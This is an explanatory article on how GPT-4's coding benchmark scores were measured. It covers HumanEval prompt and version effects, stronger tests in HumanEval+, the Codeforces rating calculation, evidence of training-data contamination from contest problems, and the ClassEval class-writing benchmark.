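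Scores for larger k help show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or solves them on some attempts, which pass@1 can't show. Two models could both score 50% at pass@1 on a pair of tasks, one by always solving the first task and never the second, and the other by solving each task half the time. With ten attempts per task, the first model would still score 50%, but the second would score 99.9%. Codex was more like the second model. Its largest version scored 28.8% with one attempt, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with 100, so it could sometimes solve many tasks that it usually failed.

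The best temperature also depends on k, so a model's best pass@1 and pass@100 scores may come from different temperatures. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. A higher temperature makes the solutions more varied, which helps when only one of them has to be right.

### Why GPT-4's score ranges from 67% to 88%

OpenAI's score of 67.0%, or about 110 tasks solved, came from the base model, which is GPT-4 before its training on human feedback. OpenAI used a zero-shot prompt. Other researchers mostly tested the chat version, which OpenAI sold access to.

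Hajali and Budvytis (2023), in *Function-constrained Program Synthesis*, tested the chat version with three prompts at a temperature of 0. It scored 67.1% when given only the text of the task, and 73.7% with the added instruction "Complete the code." The third prompt specified how to format the answer, and the researchers used a small program, called a parser, to extract the code from the reply. The same model then scored 85.4%, solving 140 tasks, 30 more than with the first prompt, although the prompt contained no solved examples.

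They attribute the difference to chat models' tendency to put code between formatting marks or surround it with comments to the user. If the harness runs the whole reply as Python, the extra characters cause a syntax error, and the task counts as failed even if the code is right. This probably accounts for much of the difference but may not account for all 30 tasks, because a new prompt can also change the program the model writes.

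OpenAI's 67.0% came from a base model, which continues a text instead of replying to a user and is much less likely to add chat formatting. The same explanation therefore probably doesn't apply to that score, even though it almost equals the 67.1%. The experiment shows why the chat version scored anywhere from 67% to 85%, but not what the base model would have scored with a better prompt.

The version of the chat model also affects the score. Li and Murr (2024), in *HumanEval on LLMs Revisted in Late 2023*, tested two dated versions with the same software. The June 2023 version scored 82.7% and the November 2023 version 85.7%. With ten attempts per task, the June version solved 157 of the 164 tasks and the November version solved 161. Liu and colleagues obtained the highest single-attempt score, 88.4%, by always taking the most likely token.

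| Source | Version of GPT-4 | Prompt or setting | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Base model | Zero-shot | 67.0% |
| Hajali and Budvytis | Chat version | Task text only | 67.1% |
| Hajali and Budvytis | Chat version | "Complete the code." | 73.7% |
| Hajali and Budvytis | Chat version | Format instructions and parser | 85.4% |
| Li and Murr | gpt-4-0613 | Zero-shot | 82.7% |
| Li and Murr | gpt-4-1106-preview | Zero-shot | 85.7% |
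| Liu and colleagues | Chat version | Most likely token | 88.4% |

The prompt also changed GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. In the experiment by Hajali and Budvytis, GPT-3.5 scored 34.1% with the task text alone, 70.0% with the short instruction and 71.3% with the format instructions. GPT-4 led by 33, 4 and 14 percentage points respectively. In OpenAI's own results, it led by 19 points.

OpenAI may not have used the chat version of GPT-3.5 for that comparison. GPT-3.5's score of 48.1% is close to the 48.2% that Li and Murr list for code-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI code-completion model, and well below the 72.2% they list for the version of GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT. If OpenAI did use a model without chat training, the comparison was a fair one between two base models, but it is weak evidence of how the two chat products differed.

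Scaffolds produced even higher scores. Li and Murr cite 91.0% for Reflexion, in which a model reviews its earlier attempts, and 94.4% for Language Agent Tree Search, which explores several lines of solution. Such results should be compared with those of a well-prompted model without a scaffold. Hajali and Budvytis note that Parsel, a system that breaks a problem into smaller functions, had reached 85.1%, no better than GPT-4 with format instructions alone.

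They also made HumanEval harder without changing its tasks or tests. They wrote 21 replacements for common Python functions, such as `get_length` for `len`, and told GPT-4 to use only these. Its score fell from 85.4% to 73.9%. Part of that fall could be due to tasks that needed a function missing from the list, so they also looked at 69 tasks known to be solvable with the replacements. On these, its score fell from 94.2% to 78.2%.

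GPT-4 used a forbidden function in 42.7% of its solutions, but the researchers did not mark it down for that, so the fall in its score reflects programs that did not work. Even in very short programs, GPT-4 did worse when it had to use functions that it had not seen in training. Hajali (2023) reports in his master's thesis on the same project, *Function Constrained Program Synthesis*, that GPT-4's score recovered to 81.2% when a model wrote additional helper functions for the tasks GPT-4 had failed.

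### What stronger tests changed

Liu and colleagues suspected that wrong programs were passing HumanEval's few tests. They built a system called EvalPlus to generate more tests, and named the extended benchmark HumanEval+. For each task, ChatGPT first suggested about 30 difficult inputs. A program then altered these to make about 1,000 more, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. A reference solution supplied the correct result for each input. For 83 tasks, the researchers also wrote conditions to exclude invalid inputs, such as a negative number where the task only makes sense for positive ones. HumanEval+ averages 764 tests per task.

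GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, or from 145 solved tasks to 125. About one in seven solutions that the original tests accepted was wrong.

Task 58 shows how a wrong solution can pass. The function must return the elements common to two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the common elements but then turned the result into a set, a Python data type that removes repeats and does not preserve order.

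The original tests missed the mistake because of how Python stores small sets. A small set has eight slots, and Python normally puts a whole number in the slot given by its remainder when divided by eight. So 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in the right order, but 8 has a remainder of 0 and comes out first. The last row of the table is one of the new tests.

| First list | Second list | Correct result | ChatGPT's program |
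|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

A few well-chosen tests catch nearly as many errors as hundreds of generated ones. Liu and colleagues selected smaller test sets from the full collection in different ways. Tests chosen to run every branch of the reference solution lowered GPT-4's score only to 86.0%, while those that had caught other models' mistakes lowered it to 78.7% with an average of just 13.8 tests per task. GPT-4 was therefore making many of the same mistakes as weaker models, and running every branch was not enough to expose them.

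Liu and colleagues also found faults in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11%. Ten had incorrect logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One function that checks dates rejects the 31st of every month because its author left out a pair of brackets. No original test includes such a date. These faults did not necessarily affect GPT-4's original score, since most tests compare a program's output with a stored answer and don't run the reference solution. But EvalPlus uses the reference solutions to calculate the right answers, so the researchers had to rewrite them first.

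Vague task descriptions, by contrast, can make a model look worse than it is. One task asks for "the even digits between a and b". Li and Murr reproduce an answer that returns all even numbers in the range, so for 2 and 10 it gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The tests reject this because 10 is not a single digit. However, one example in the prompt hints at this by giving an empty list for 10 and 14.

Stronger tests also changed the order of some models, though GPT-4 stayed first. On the original tests, two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than ChatGPT. On HumanEval+, WizardCoder scored 64.6% and Phind 67.1%, against 63.4% for ChatGPT. These leads are only two and six tasks, so they are weak evidence that either model was better.

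### LeetCode and the effect of difficulty

GPT-4 solved 55 of the 166 LeetCode problems (33%) across three difficulty levels, but this total depends heavily on the mix of problems. It solved 76% of the easy problems and 7% of the hard ones. HumanEval's tasks also vary in difficulty, and its single percentage doesn't show how results differ between easier and harder tasks.

OpenAI doesn't say which LeetCode problems it chose, how many attempts it allowed or how it checked the answers. It listed the LeetCode results with those of the exams, which it ran on the chat-trained model, whereas the HumanEval score comes from the base model. The difference between 67% on HumanEval and 26% on medium LeetCode problems may therefore partly reflect the model version or the grading. The drop from easy to hard LeetCode problems is better evidence of how difficulty affects GPT-4's performance, because OpenAI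 presumably treated all three levels the same way.

Codex had shown a similar pattern two years earlier. Chen and colleagues tested it on the 5,000 test problems in APPS, a collection from programming websites. Most of the problems require a complete program rather than a single function. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems, 0.14% of the interview problems and 0.02% of the competition problems.

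More attempts raised the scores but did not remove the gap. The researchers drew 1,000 solutions per problem and kept only those that passed the three examples in the problem statement. A solution picked from these was correct for 22.8% of introductory problems and 3.0% of competition problems. Some programs gave right answers but exceeded the three-second time limit, a requirement that matters much less in HumanEval.

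A coding task can be hard for a model just because it has many steps, even if it needs no clever algorithm. Chen and colleagues also chained simple instructions, such as "convert the string to lowercase", and asked Codex to carry them out in order. Each additional instruction cut the pass rate by a factor of two to three. At that rate, Codex would complete a chain of five instructions 16 to 81 times less often than a single one. A human programmer who can manage two such steps can usually manage five. These results are for Codex, and GPT-4 was a much stronger model.

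### How OpenAI calculated the Codeforces rating

Codeforces ratings are based on the Elo system, which was designed for chess. A player's rating predicts how well they will do against others. In standard Elo, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as that opponent. Doing better than predicted raises the rating, and doing worse lowers it.

OpenAI tested each model on ten recent contests of about six problems each, and allowed ten attempts per problem. Using recent contests reduced the chance that the solutions were in the training data. After each contest, OpenAI repeatedly updated the model's rating using the same result until the rating stopped changing. At this equilibrium rating, the model's expected result matches its actual result. OpenAI simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the equilibrium ratings over all ten contests.

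This procedure is very sensitive to contests in which the model solves nothing. A person who fails every problem in one contest loses some points but keeps most of their rating. OpenAI's calculation repeats the rating adjustment for that result until the model's rating reaches 0. This happened in about half of the simulations.

GPT-4's final rating of 392 is therefore an average of many zeros and some much higher ratings. If half of GPT-4's own simulations ended at 0, the others must have averaged about 784. Its highest rating in a single contest was about 1300, compared with about 1000 for GPT-3.5. A different averaging method could have given GPT-4 a noticeably higher final rating.

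The underlying result is still poor. GPT-4 had ten attempts at each problem, and in roughly half of the simulated contests it did not solve a single problem. Li and Murr's versions of GPT-4 solved at least 95% of HumanEval with ten attempts. The rating put GPT-4 below the 5th percentile of people who take part in programming contests. They are probably better at such problems than the average programmer, so the figure does not mean that 95% of all programmers could beat GPT-4.

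OpenAI's report showed that GPT-4's success rate fell sharply as problems got harder. These problems were all self-contained, so GPT-4 didn't have to understand an existing project or share stored data between functions. Realistic software work requires both but often needs no difficult algorithm, so the drop from easy to hard contest problems doesn't predict how far GPT-4's score would fall on ordinary software.

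### HumanEval and programming contests in 2026

HumanEval no longer distinguishes between strong models. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) note that models were already solving more than 90% of its tasks at the first attempt, which leaves at most 16 unsolved. Some of the remaining failures may come from vague task descriptions rather than a lack of skill. Newer benchmarks require longer programs with more dependencies. *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), for example, tests GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on whole classes.

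GPT-4's contest results are just as out of date. The best models of 2026 solve contest problems far harder than the ones GPT-4 failed, so GPT-4's rating of 392 can't be used to estimate their ability.

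## Whether the test questions were in the training data

A model that has read a test question and its answer may repeat the answer without working it out. OpenAI checked for this contamination by searching GPT-4's training data for text from the test questions, and concluded that it had very little effect on the exam results. Outside researchers tested GPT-4 on programming problems from before and after its training cutoff of September 2021. It solved most of the easy older problems and very few of the newer ones.

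### OpenAI's search for matching text

OpenAI describes a search with four steps:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the question and the training data, leaving only letters and digits.
2. Pick three random stretches of 50 characters from the question, or take the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Count the question as contaminated if any of the three stretches appears in the training data.
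4. Remove the contaminated questions and calculate the score again from the rest.

An invented question shows how this can miss a copy: "Maria buys 12 apples at 3 dollars each and sells them for 50 dollars. What is her profit?" After the first step, 70 characters remain:

`Mariabuys12applesat3dollarseachandsellsthemfor50dollarsWhatisherprofit`

The question contains 21 different stretches of 50 characters, and all of them include the selling price. If the training data contains the same question with a price of 60 dollars instead, none of the stretches will match. The search then treats the question as new, even though the model was trained on the same problem with one number changed.

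A change of name is easier to catch here. If the training data has "Helen" instead of "Maria", only the five stretches that start inside the name fail to match. The search misses the copy only if all three random picks come from those five, which happens about 1% of the time. In a long question, the search would usually catch a copy with a single change anywhere, but it would miss one that was changed throughout or completely reworded. Narayanan and Kapoor called the method brittle in AI Snake Oil and recommended measuring how similar two texts are instead. They admitted that there is no objective cutoff for when two texts are too similar.

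The search can also produce false matches, because it compares the question or its accompanying text and ignores the answer. If an exam prints a famous poem and asks about its imagery, the poem will match even if the model has never seen the question. This probably happened with the 2022 AP English Literature exam. All three essay questions matched, although the exam took place after GPT-4's training cutoff. Such questions often quote published literature or reuse instructions from earlier years. OpenAI included a small amount of later text in the training data, so a true match is possible but less likely.

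### What the search found

| Test | Questions matched | Score on all questions | Score without matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 92% | 2/5 | Not calculated |
| AP US History | 73% | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 (~88th percentile) | 169 (~97th) |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 (~80th) | 165 (~85th) |
| HumanEval | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment | 19% | 75% | 75% |
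| SAT Math | 7% | 710 (~91st) | 700 (~89th) |
| USA Biolympiad | 3% | 87/150 | 87/150 |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298/400 | 298/400 |
| LeetCode and Codeforces | 0% | Unchanged | Unchanged |

OpenAI reported the lower of the two scores for each exam, so GPT-4's published LSAT score is 163 and its SAT Math score is 700. It did not do this for HumanEval, where the published 67.0% includes the matched tasks.

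On the LSAT, GPT-4 answered 25 of the 39 matched questions correctly (64.1%) and 51 of the other 61 (83.6%). This is surprising, because if it had memorised the matched questions, it should have done better on them. The matched questions may have been harder, or the matches may have come from quoted passages that didn't help with the answers. Some of the gap could also be chance. OpenAI made this comparison for dozens of exam sections, and some gaps went the other way. In AP English Literature's multiple-choice section, GPT-4 got 76% of the matched questions right and 60% of the rest.

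On HumanEval, removing the matched tasks lowered GPT-4's score by 1.4 percentage points, which implies that it solved about 71% of the matched tasks and 66% of the others. The difference is small and in the direction contamination would produce.

OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect because the score differences were mostly small and went in both directions. That is reasonable evidence against a large effect from exact copies. But errors in the search would hide a real effect, because reworded copies in the unmatched group and unseen questions in the matched group would make the two groups' scores more alike. OpenAI also did not search its human-feedback training data, though it considered contamination there unlikely because that dataset is much smaller.

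In one clear case, the search found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, had accidentally entered the training data, so OpenAI left it out of the results. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) points out that every BIG-bench file contains a marker indicating that developers should exclude it. Developers have to look for the marker for this to work.

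### Older and newer contest problems

Researchers outside OpenAI could not repeat the search. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed ten leading models and found that none of their developers had disclosed the training data. Some had disclosed the training cutoff date, however, which allows another test. A model cannot have memorised a problem written after that date, so if it solves older problems much more often than equally hard newer ones, contamination is a likely reason.

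Programming contests are useful for testing whether questions were in a model's training data, because they constantly release new problems and a computer can mark the answers. In March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, Horace He, who helped create the APPS collection of programming problems, tested it on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. GPT-4 solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. The sample is small, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference. If ten of the 20 problems were solved and age made no difference, the probability that all ten would be the older ones is 1 in 184,756.

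Narayanan and Kapoor then tested easy problems from different parts of 2021 and reported in AI Snake Oil that GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the link must have come from its training. This shows that GPT-4 had memorized where the problem appeared, but not that it had memorized the solution.

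In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on almost 5,000 Codeforces problems. They submitted its programs to the Codeforces website, which ran its full set of tests on them. The older problems date from October 2010 to September 2021, and the newer ones from October 2021 to November 2023.

| Difficulty rating | Problems | Older, one attempt | Newer, one attempt | Older, any of five | Newer, any of five |
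|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 (easy) | 1,683 | 81.4% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 20.1% |
| 1200–1600 (medium) | 1,821 | 43.7% | 0% | 69.0% | 3.1% |
| 1700–2400 (hard) | 1,453 | 11.4% | 0% | 21.2% | 0.9% |

Giving GPT-4 more attempts did not close the gap. Most failures were basic. About 70% were wrong answers on the first test, which is usually the worked example printed in the problem. Asking GPT-4 to explain its algorithm before writing code raised its score on newer easy problems from 11.5% to 16.2%, but had no effect on hard ones. Asking it to simplify the problem statement first did not help either.

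Contamination can also distort comparisons between models. On easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 solved 73.2% and DeepSeek-Coder, an open Chinese model, solved 22.7%. On later ones, GPT-4 solved 11.5% and DeepSeek-Coder 12.5%. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the earlier scores had overstated GPT-4's lead. The second comparison is unfair to GPT-4, though, because DeepSeek-Coder is newer and had probably seen some of the later problems. DeepSeek-Coder's score on easy problems fell from 32.7% to 9.0% after March 2023.

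### Whether the newer problems were harder

A drop in GPT-4's scores at its training cutoff is weak evidence that it had seen the earlier problems if the later ones were also harder. Huang and colleagues compared problems with similar difficulty ratings, but Codeforces bases these ratings on how contestants perform. If contestants improved over the years, a newer problem could be harder than an older one with the same rating. That change would be gradual, though, so it would not explain why GPT-4 went from regularly solving easy problems to solving none within about a week of September 2021.

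GPT-4 Turbo, a second version of GPT-4 with a training cutoff of April 2023, provides a better check. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, it did slightly worse than the original GPT-4 on easy problems from before the original's September 2021 cutoff, but better on easy problems from between the two cutoffs. Its results fell on problems from after April 2023. If the problems had become harder in September 2021, GPT-4 Turbo should have struggled with them too. If it were just a better programmer, it should also have done better on the oldest problems.

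Human results can indicate how much harder the newer problems were. *Unmasking the Giant* (Arefin, Heya and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 723 LeetCode problems and recorded the share of human submissions that LeetCode had accepted for each problem.

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.3% | 26.4% | −38.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.9% | 12.6% | −40.3 |
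| Human submissions | 51.2% | 44.8% | −6.4 |

The newer problems seem somewhat harder, but GPT-4's score fell six times as far as the human acceptance rate. Its score also fell within each level of difficulty. On algorithm problems, it dropped from 96% to 58% on easy ones, from 75% to 30% on medium ones and from 45% to 5% on hard ones.

The same researchers then removed the constraints and examples, which a programmer needs to know exactly what a problem asks for, from 673 problems. On older problems, GPT-4 did almost as well without these details (64.2%) as with them (65.3%), but on newer ones its score fell from 26.4% to 18.6%. This suggests that it partly recognised the older problems and filled in the missing details from memory. It could not have memorised the newer problems, so it must have correctly inferred the missing details in those it solved.

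Roberts and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of memorisation. If GPT-4 learned solutions from the internet, it should do better on problems that appear there more often. For 8,116 Codeforces problems, they counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. They then used a regression to estimate how the number of appearances affected GPT-4's performance, holding the problem's difficulty constant.

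GPT-4's odds of passing a test are its chance of passing divided by its chance of failing. For problems from before the cutoff, each unit increase in the logarithm of GitHub appearances multiplied those odds by 1.045. For later problems this multiplier, called the odds ratio, was 1.000, indicating no effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.986 to 1.014. The interval excludes 1.045, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the smaller number of newer problems.

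The effect is small. If GPT-4 passes half the tests, an odds ratio of 1.045 raises that to about 51%, so GitHub appearances explain little of the large fall that Huang and colleagues found. The effect matters because it disappears at the cutoff. If popular problems were simply easier in some way that the ratings miss, the effect should continue afterwards.

The effect was larger on Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. The odds ratio was 1.478 before the cutoff, and GPT-4 solved none of the 70 or so newer puzzles. But the researchers asked GPT-4 for the final number without letting it run a program, which makes new puzzles extremely difficult.

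Some of Roberts and colleagues' results fit the memorisation theory less well. GPT-4 was no better at recalling the titles of problems that appeared more often on GitHub, and it was worse at recalling their topic labels. The newer Codeforces problems also had longer test inputs than the older ones. Roberts and colleagues accept that some unknown difference could affect both the problems and GPT-4's results.

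Contamination is still the best explanation for most of the fall, because it accounts for the timing, the results of GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller change in human results. GPT-4 may have combined explanations of the method, or several slightly different solutions, from its training data rather than memorising every older solution word for word. Either way, its score on older contest problems greatly overstated how well it could solve new ones.

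### Which launch scores this affects

The objection that test questions were in the training data does not apply to GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392, because OpenAI used recent contests, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted when they publicised Horace He's result. The low rating is consistent with GPT-4's failures on newer problems.

The LeetCode scores probably were not inflated by training on the test questions either. OpenAI found no matches between the problems and the training data, though it did not say when the problems were published. GPT-4's scores, such as 26% on medium problems, are much closer to those Arefin and colleagues found on problems published after the training cutoff than on earlier ones.

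Of the coding scores, HumanEval's is the most likely to be affected by training on the test questions. The benchmark was public before the training cutoff, and a quarter of its tasks matched the training data. All 164 tasks came out together, so researchers cannot compare results on older and newer tasks within it, but they can compare HumanEval scores with scores on new problems of similar difficulty. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on HumanEval+, the version with more tests, and on easy contest problems released since September 2023. Commercial models did about equally well on both, but many open models with extra training did much worse on the new problems. One small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the new problems.

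This is good evidence that memorisation did not produce most of GPT-4's HumanEval score. GPT-4's score of 11.7% on new easy Codeforces problems does not contradict this, because the easy problems in this comparison came almost entirely from LeetCode and AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, and Jain and colleagues found Codeforces problems considerably harder.

The bar exam score shows little sign of contamination. OpenAI found no matching questions in the training data, and the written questions came from July 2022, after the training cutoff. The multiple-choice questions came from a practice exam, so reworded versions of them could have been in the training data. No one has published a comparison of GPT-4's bar exam scores by question date, and the Codeforces results are not a substitute. Kapoor and colleagues say contamination may have inflated the score, but outsiders cannot know without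 access to the training data.

### The MBPP audit and continuously renewed tests

*MHPP* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found contamination in another coding benchmark, MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks that researchers often use alongside HumanEval. The people who wrote MBPP's tasks were allowed to consult the internet, and nobody filtered out questions copied from websites. Dai and colleagues searched the web for each question in the test set and counted it as contaminated if a page's text was more than 70% similar. By this measure, 65.4% were contaminated.

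That figure measures how many questions are available online, not how many were in GPT-4's training data, and some websites may have copied questions from MBPP after its release. The audit also found that 18.8% of the errors made by strong models such as GPT-4 came from faulty tasks, with unclear descriptions, missing constraints or incorrect tests, which makes scores too low. The audit does not affect OpenAI's launch results, which did not include MBPP.

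Dai and colleagues responded by writing 210 new problems and keeping the solutions and tests private. Researchers must submit their models' answers to get a score. This protects the problems for a while, but outsiders cannot inspect the tests for mistakes.

LiveCodeBench instead keeps adding public problems. By mid-2024 it had 511, released between May 2023 and May 2024. Jain and colleagues recorded each problem's release date so they could score a model only on problems released after its training cutoff. They found signs of contamination in several models. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did worse on LeetCode problems released from November 2023 onward, around its cutoff. A DeepSeek model without chat training scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September.

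GPT-4 Turbo's scores showed no such fall over the same months. All the problems came out after its April 2023 cutoff, so none were old enough to be in its training data. Its steady results suggest that the LeetCode problems did not suddenly become harder. The models whose LeetCode scores fell showed no similar drop on AtCoder, so contamination can differ between websites even for the same model.

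A question's date is an imperfect guide to whether a model saw it in training, because a model's knowledge does not end sharply at its cutoff. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) tested models on questions, all built in the same way, about facts that had changed over time. Most models did worse after their cutoffs, but some began to decline earlier, probably because their training data contained less text about the most recent months. A model whose scores do not drop may still have seen the questions. Kapoor and colleagues note that a company could unintentionally train a model on newer exam questions if users type them into a chatbot.

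Researchers still have no standard way to measure contamination, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025), and recent comparisons by date give mixed results. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used 208 questions whose answers became known on specific dates. Models did better on questions settled before their training cutoffs, by 5 percentage points (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 26 (Claude Sonnet). On the 94 uncontaminated questions, Claude Opus dropped from second place to ninth. With so few questions, some changes in rank are probably due to chance.

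*LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand online discussions, found that models did not consistently do better on older threads. It compared 2008–2018 threads from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange with early-2026 threads from the technology forum Hacker News. The two sites host different kinds of discussion, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden an effect of contamination.

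## Code with shared state and data structures

Unlike HumanEval's functions, much ordinary software keeps state, which is data that persists between calls and can be read or changed by several functions. A shop's software, for example, must track how many items are left after each sale. Du and colleagues built the ClassEval benchmark to test this kind of programming. In July 2023, GPT-4 solved 37.0% of the benchmark's tasks.

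Each task in ClassEval is to write a Python class, which groups functions, called methods, with the data they share, called fields. There are 100 classes with 412 methods in total. Du and colleagues spent about 500 hours writing them by hand so that models would not have seen them in training. The largest groups are management systems, such as one for booking films (27 classes), and data formatting (26). They left out networking, graphical interfaces and other subjects that are hard to check with simple tests.

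The classes average 45.7 lines, four times the length of a HumanEval solution. Only 58 of the methods (14.1%) are standalone, while 269 (65.5%) use a field and 107 (26.0%) call another method in the same class.

### The vending machine

The model receives a skeleton of the class, with only the code inside the methods missing. The skeleton includes the name and purpose of the class, the libraries to load, and the constructor, which sets the fields to their starting values. For each method, it includes the opening line, a description and usually some examples.

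One of the classes simulates a vending machine. It has one field for the customer's balance and another for the inventory. The inventory is a dictionary, a Python structure that stores values under keys. For example, a price of 1.25 and a quantity of 10 are stored under the key "Coke". The method `purchase_item` takes the name of a product and returns the remaining balance, or false if the product is out of stock. The method must also reduce the product's quantity by one.

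This invented version leaves out that last step:

```python
def purchase_item(self, item_name):
    item = self.inventory.get(item_name)
    if item is None or item['quantity'] == 0 or self.balance < item['price']:
        return False
    self.balance -= item['price']
    return self.balance
```

If the customer has paid 1.25 and buys a Coke, the method correctly returns 0.0. This version would pass a HumanEval-style test, which checks only the returned value. But the machine still records ten Cokes, so it would keep selling them after they ran out. The code fails ClassEval's test, which also checks that the inventory has dropped to nine.

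That is a method-level test, which sets the fields directly and then calls a single method. ClassEval also has class-level tests, which call several methods in a row. The table shows the stock that the correct and faulty versions would record during one of these class-level tests.

| Call | Expected result | Stock, correct version | Stock, faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `insert_coin(1.25)` | 1.25 | 10 | 10 |
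| `purchase_item('Coke')` | 0.0 | 9 | 10 |
| `restock_item('Coke', 10)` | True | 19 | 20 |
| `display_items()` | Coke - $1.25 [19] | 19 | 20 |

With the faulty version, the first three calls return the expected values. The first wrong result comes from `display_items`, although that method is correct and the mistake is in `purchase_item`. Errors in shared state are hard to find for this reason.

Even tests that check the stock can miss a related mistake. Suppose `purchase_item` reduces the quantity and returns the right balance but never stores the new balance, so a customer could keep buying Cokes with the same coin. This version would pass the tests that Du and colleagues print in their paper, because no test makes a second purchase. The full set averages 33.1 tests per class and may catch it. Together the tests run 98.2% of the branches in the reference solutions, compared with 83.2% for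 HumanEval.

### GPT-4's scores

A method counts as correct if it passes all its method-level tests, and a class counts as correct only if it passes all its method-level and class-level tests. The table shows results for six of the 11 models, each of which made one attempt per class and used the most likely token at each step.

| Model | HumanEval | ClassEval, methods | ClassEval, whole classes |
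|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 52.5% | 27% |
| WizardCoder | 59.8% | 35.5% | 11% |
| Instruct-StarCoder | 34.1% | 23.4% | 10% |
| Instruct-CodeGen | 32.3% | 25.1% | 11% |
| SantaCoder | 14.6% | 27.3% | 10% |

Du and colleagues took their HumanEval scores from the paper that introduced WizardCoder rather than running the benchmark themselves, so the first column comes from a different harness. GPT-4's published HumanEval scores range from 67% to 88%, so the size of the drop depends on the source. Its score on individual methods was 23 percentage points below 85.4% but less than five below OpenAI's 67.0%. ClassEval's more thorough tests may also account for part of the difference, since GPT-4 lost 12 points on HumanEval itself when Liu and colleagues added tests. GPT-4's 37% on whole classes is far below all of these figures.

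In a second run with some randomness, GPT-4 solved 37.6% of the classes with one attempt and only 42.0% with five. The low temperature of 0.2 partly explains this small gain, but WizardCoder rose from 12.2% to 23.0% at the same setting, so GPT-4 was also unusually consistent in which classes it failed.

### From methods to whole classes

A class is only correct if all its methods are, so its score should be lower than the score for methods. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much lower. If each method is right with probability p, and errors are independent of each other, then all n methods in a class are right with probability p^n. ClassEval has 412 methods in 100 classes, or 4.12 per class. For GPT-4's 62.5%, this gives

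0.625^4.12 ≈ 0.14

If GPT-4 had done as well on these methods as on HumanEval, the result would be

0.854^4.12 ≈ 0.52

| Assumption | Whole classes correct |
|---|---|
| 85.4% of methods right, independent errors | 52% |
| 62.5% of methods right, independent errors | 14% |
| 62.5% of methods right, errors packed into as few classes as possible | 62.5% |
| GPT-4's actual result | 37% |

Requiring every method to be right would by itself lower 85.4% to about 52%. GPT-4 scored below that because it also got fewer of the individual methods right. But it scored much higher than the 14% that independent errors would produce, so its errors must have clustered, with several in some classes and none in others. This is plausible because a model that misinterprets one field is likely to make mistakes in every method that uses it.

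The calculation is rough, partly because classes vary in size, and a class with two methods is much easier to complete than one with six. If half the classes had two methods and half had six, independent errors would give about 23%, instead of the 15% for classes that all had four. Differences in size therefore probably explain some of the gap between 14% and 37%. The class-level tests make the gap smaller, because a class can fail them even when each method has passed its own tests.

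### What happened to the rankings

GPT-4 came first and GPT-3.5 second on both benchmarks, but HumanEval scores poorly predicted how the weaker models ranked. WizardCoder scored 59.8% on HumanEval and solved 11 classes, while SantaCoder scored 14.6% and solved 10. On individual methods, SantaCoder outperformed two models that had scored more than twice as high on HumanEval.

The tie on whole classes is partly due to the scoring. A model that gets a third of its methods right will rarely complete a class, so weak models all score low, perhaps by solving the same few easy classes. WizardCoder was still 8 points better than SantaCoder on individual methods, and with five attempts per class it solved 23% of classes to SantaCoder's 10%. The difference between the two models is therefore real, but much smaller than the difference in their HumanEval scores.

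### Writing the class at once or in parts

Du and colleagues tried three ways of generating each class. The scores above are from whichever worked best for each model.

- **Holistic:** the model writes the whole class in one response.
- **Incremental:** it writes one method at a time and sees the methods it has already written.
- **Compositional:** it writes each method separately, seeing the constructor and the opening lines of the other methods but not their code.

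Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best with the holistic approach, writing the whole class at once. With five attempts, GPT-4 got 6 to 9 percentage points more classes correct this way than with the other two approaches. Most of the weaker models did better writing one method at a time. Du and colleagues suggest that these models made poor use of long prompts, while the GPT models benefited from seeing all the requirements together. If so, having to write too much at once did not cause GPT-4's low score, since dividing the work lowered it further.

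### Fields, method calls and errors

All 11 models were better at using fields than at calling other methods. Du and colleagues counted the field uses and method calls in the reference solutions and calculated what share of each appeared in the models' code. GPT-4 had the highest share of both. This measure is imperfect because a model can repeat a method's code where the reference solution calls the method, which is poor style but gives the right result.

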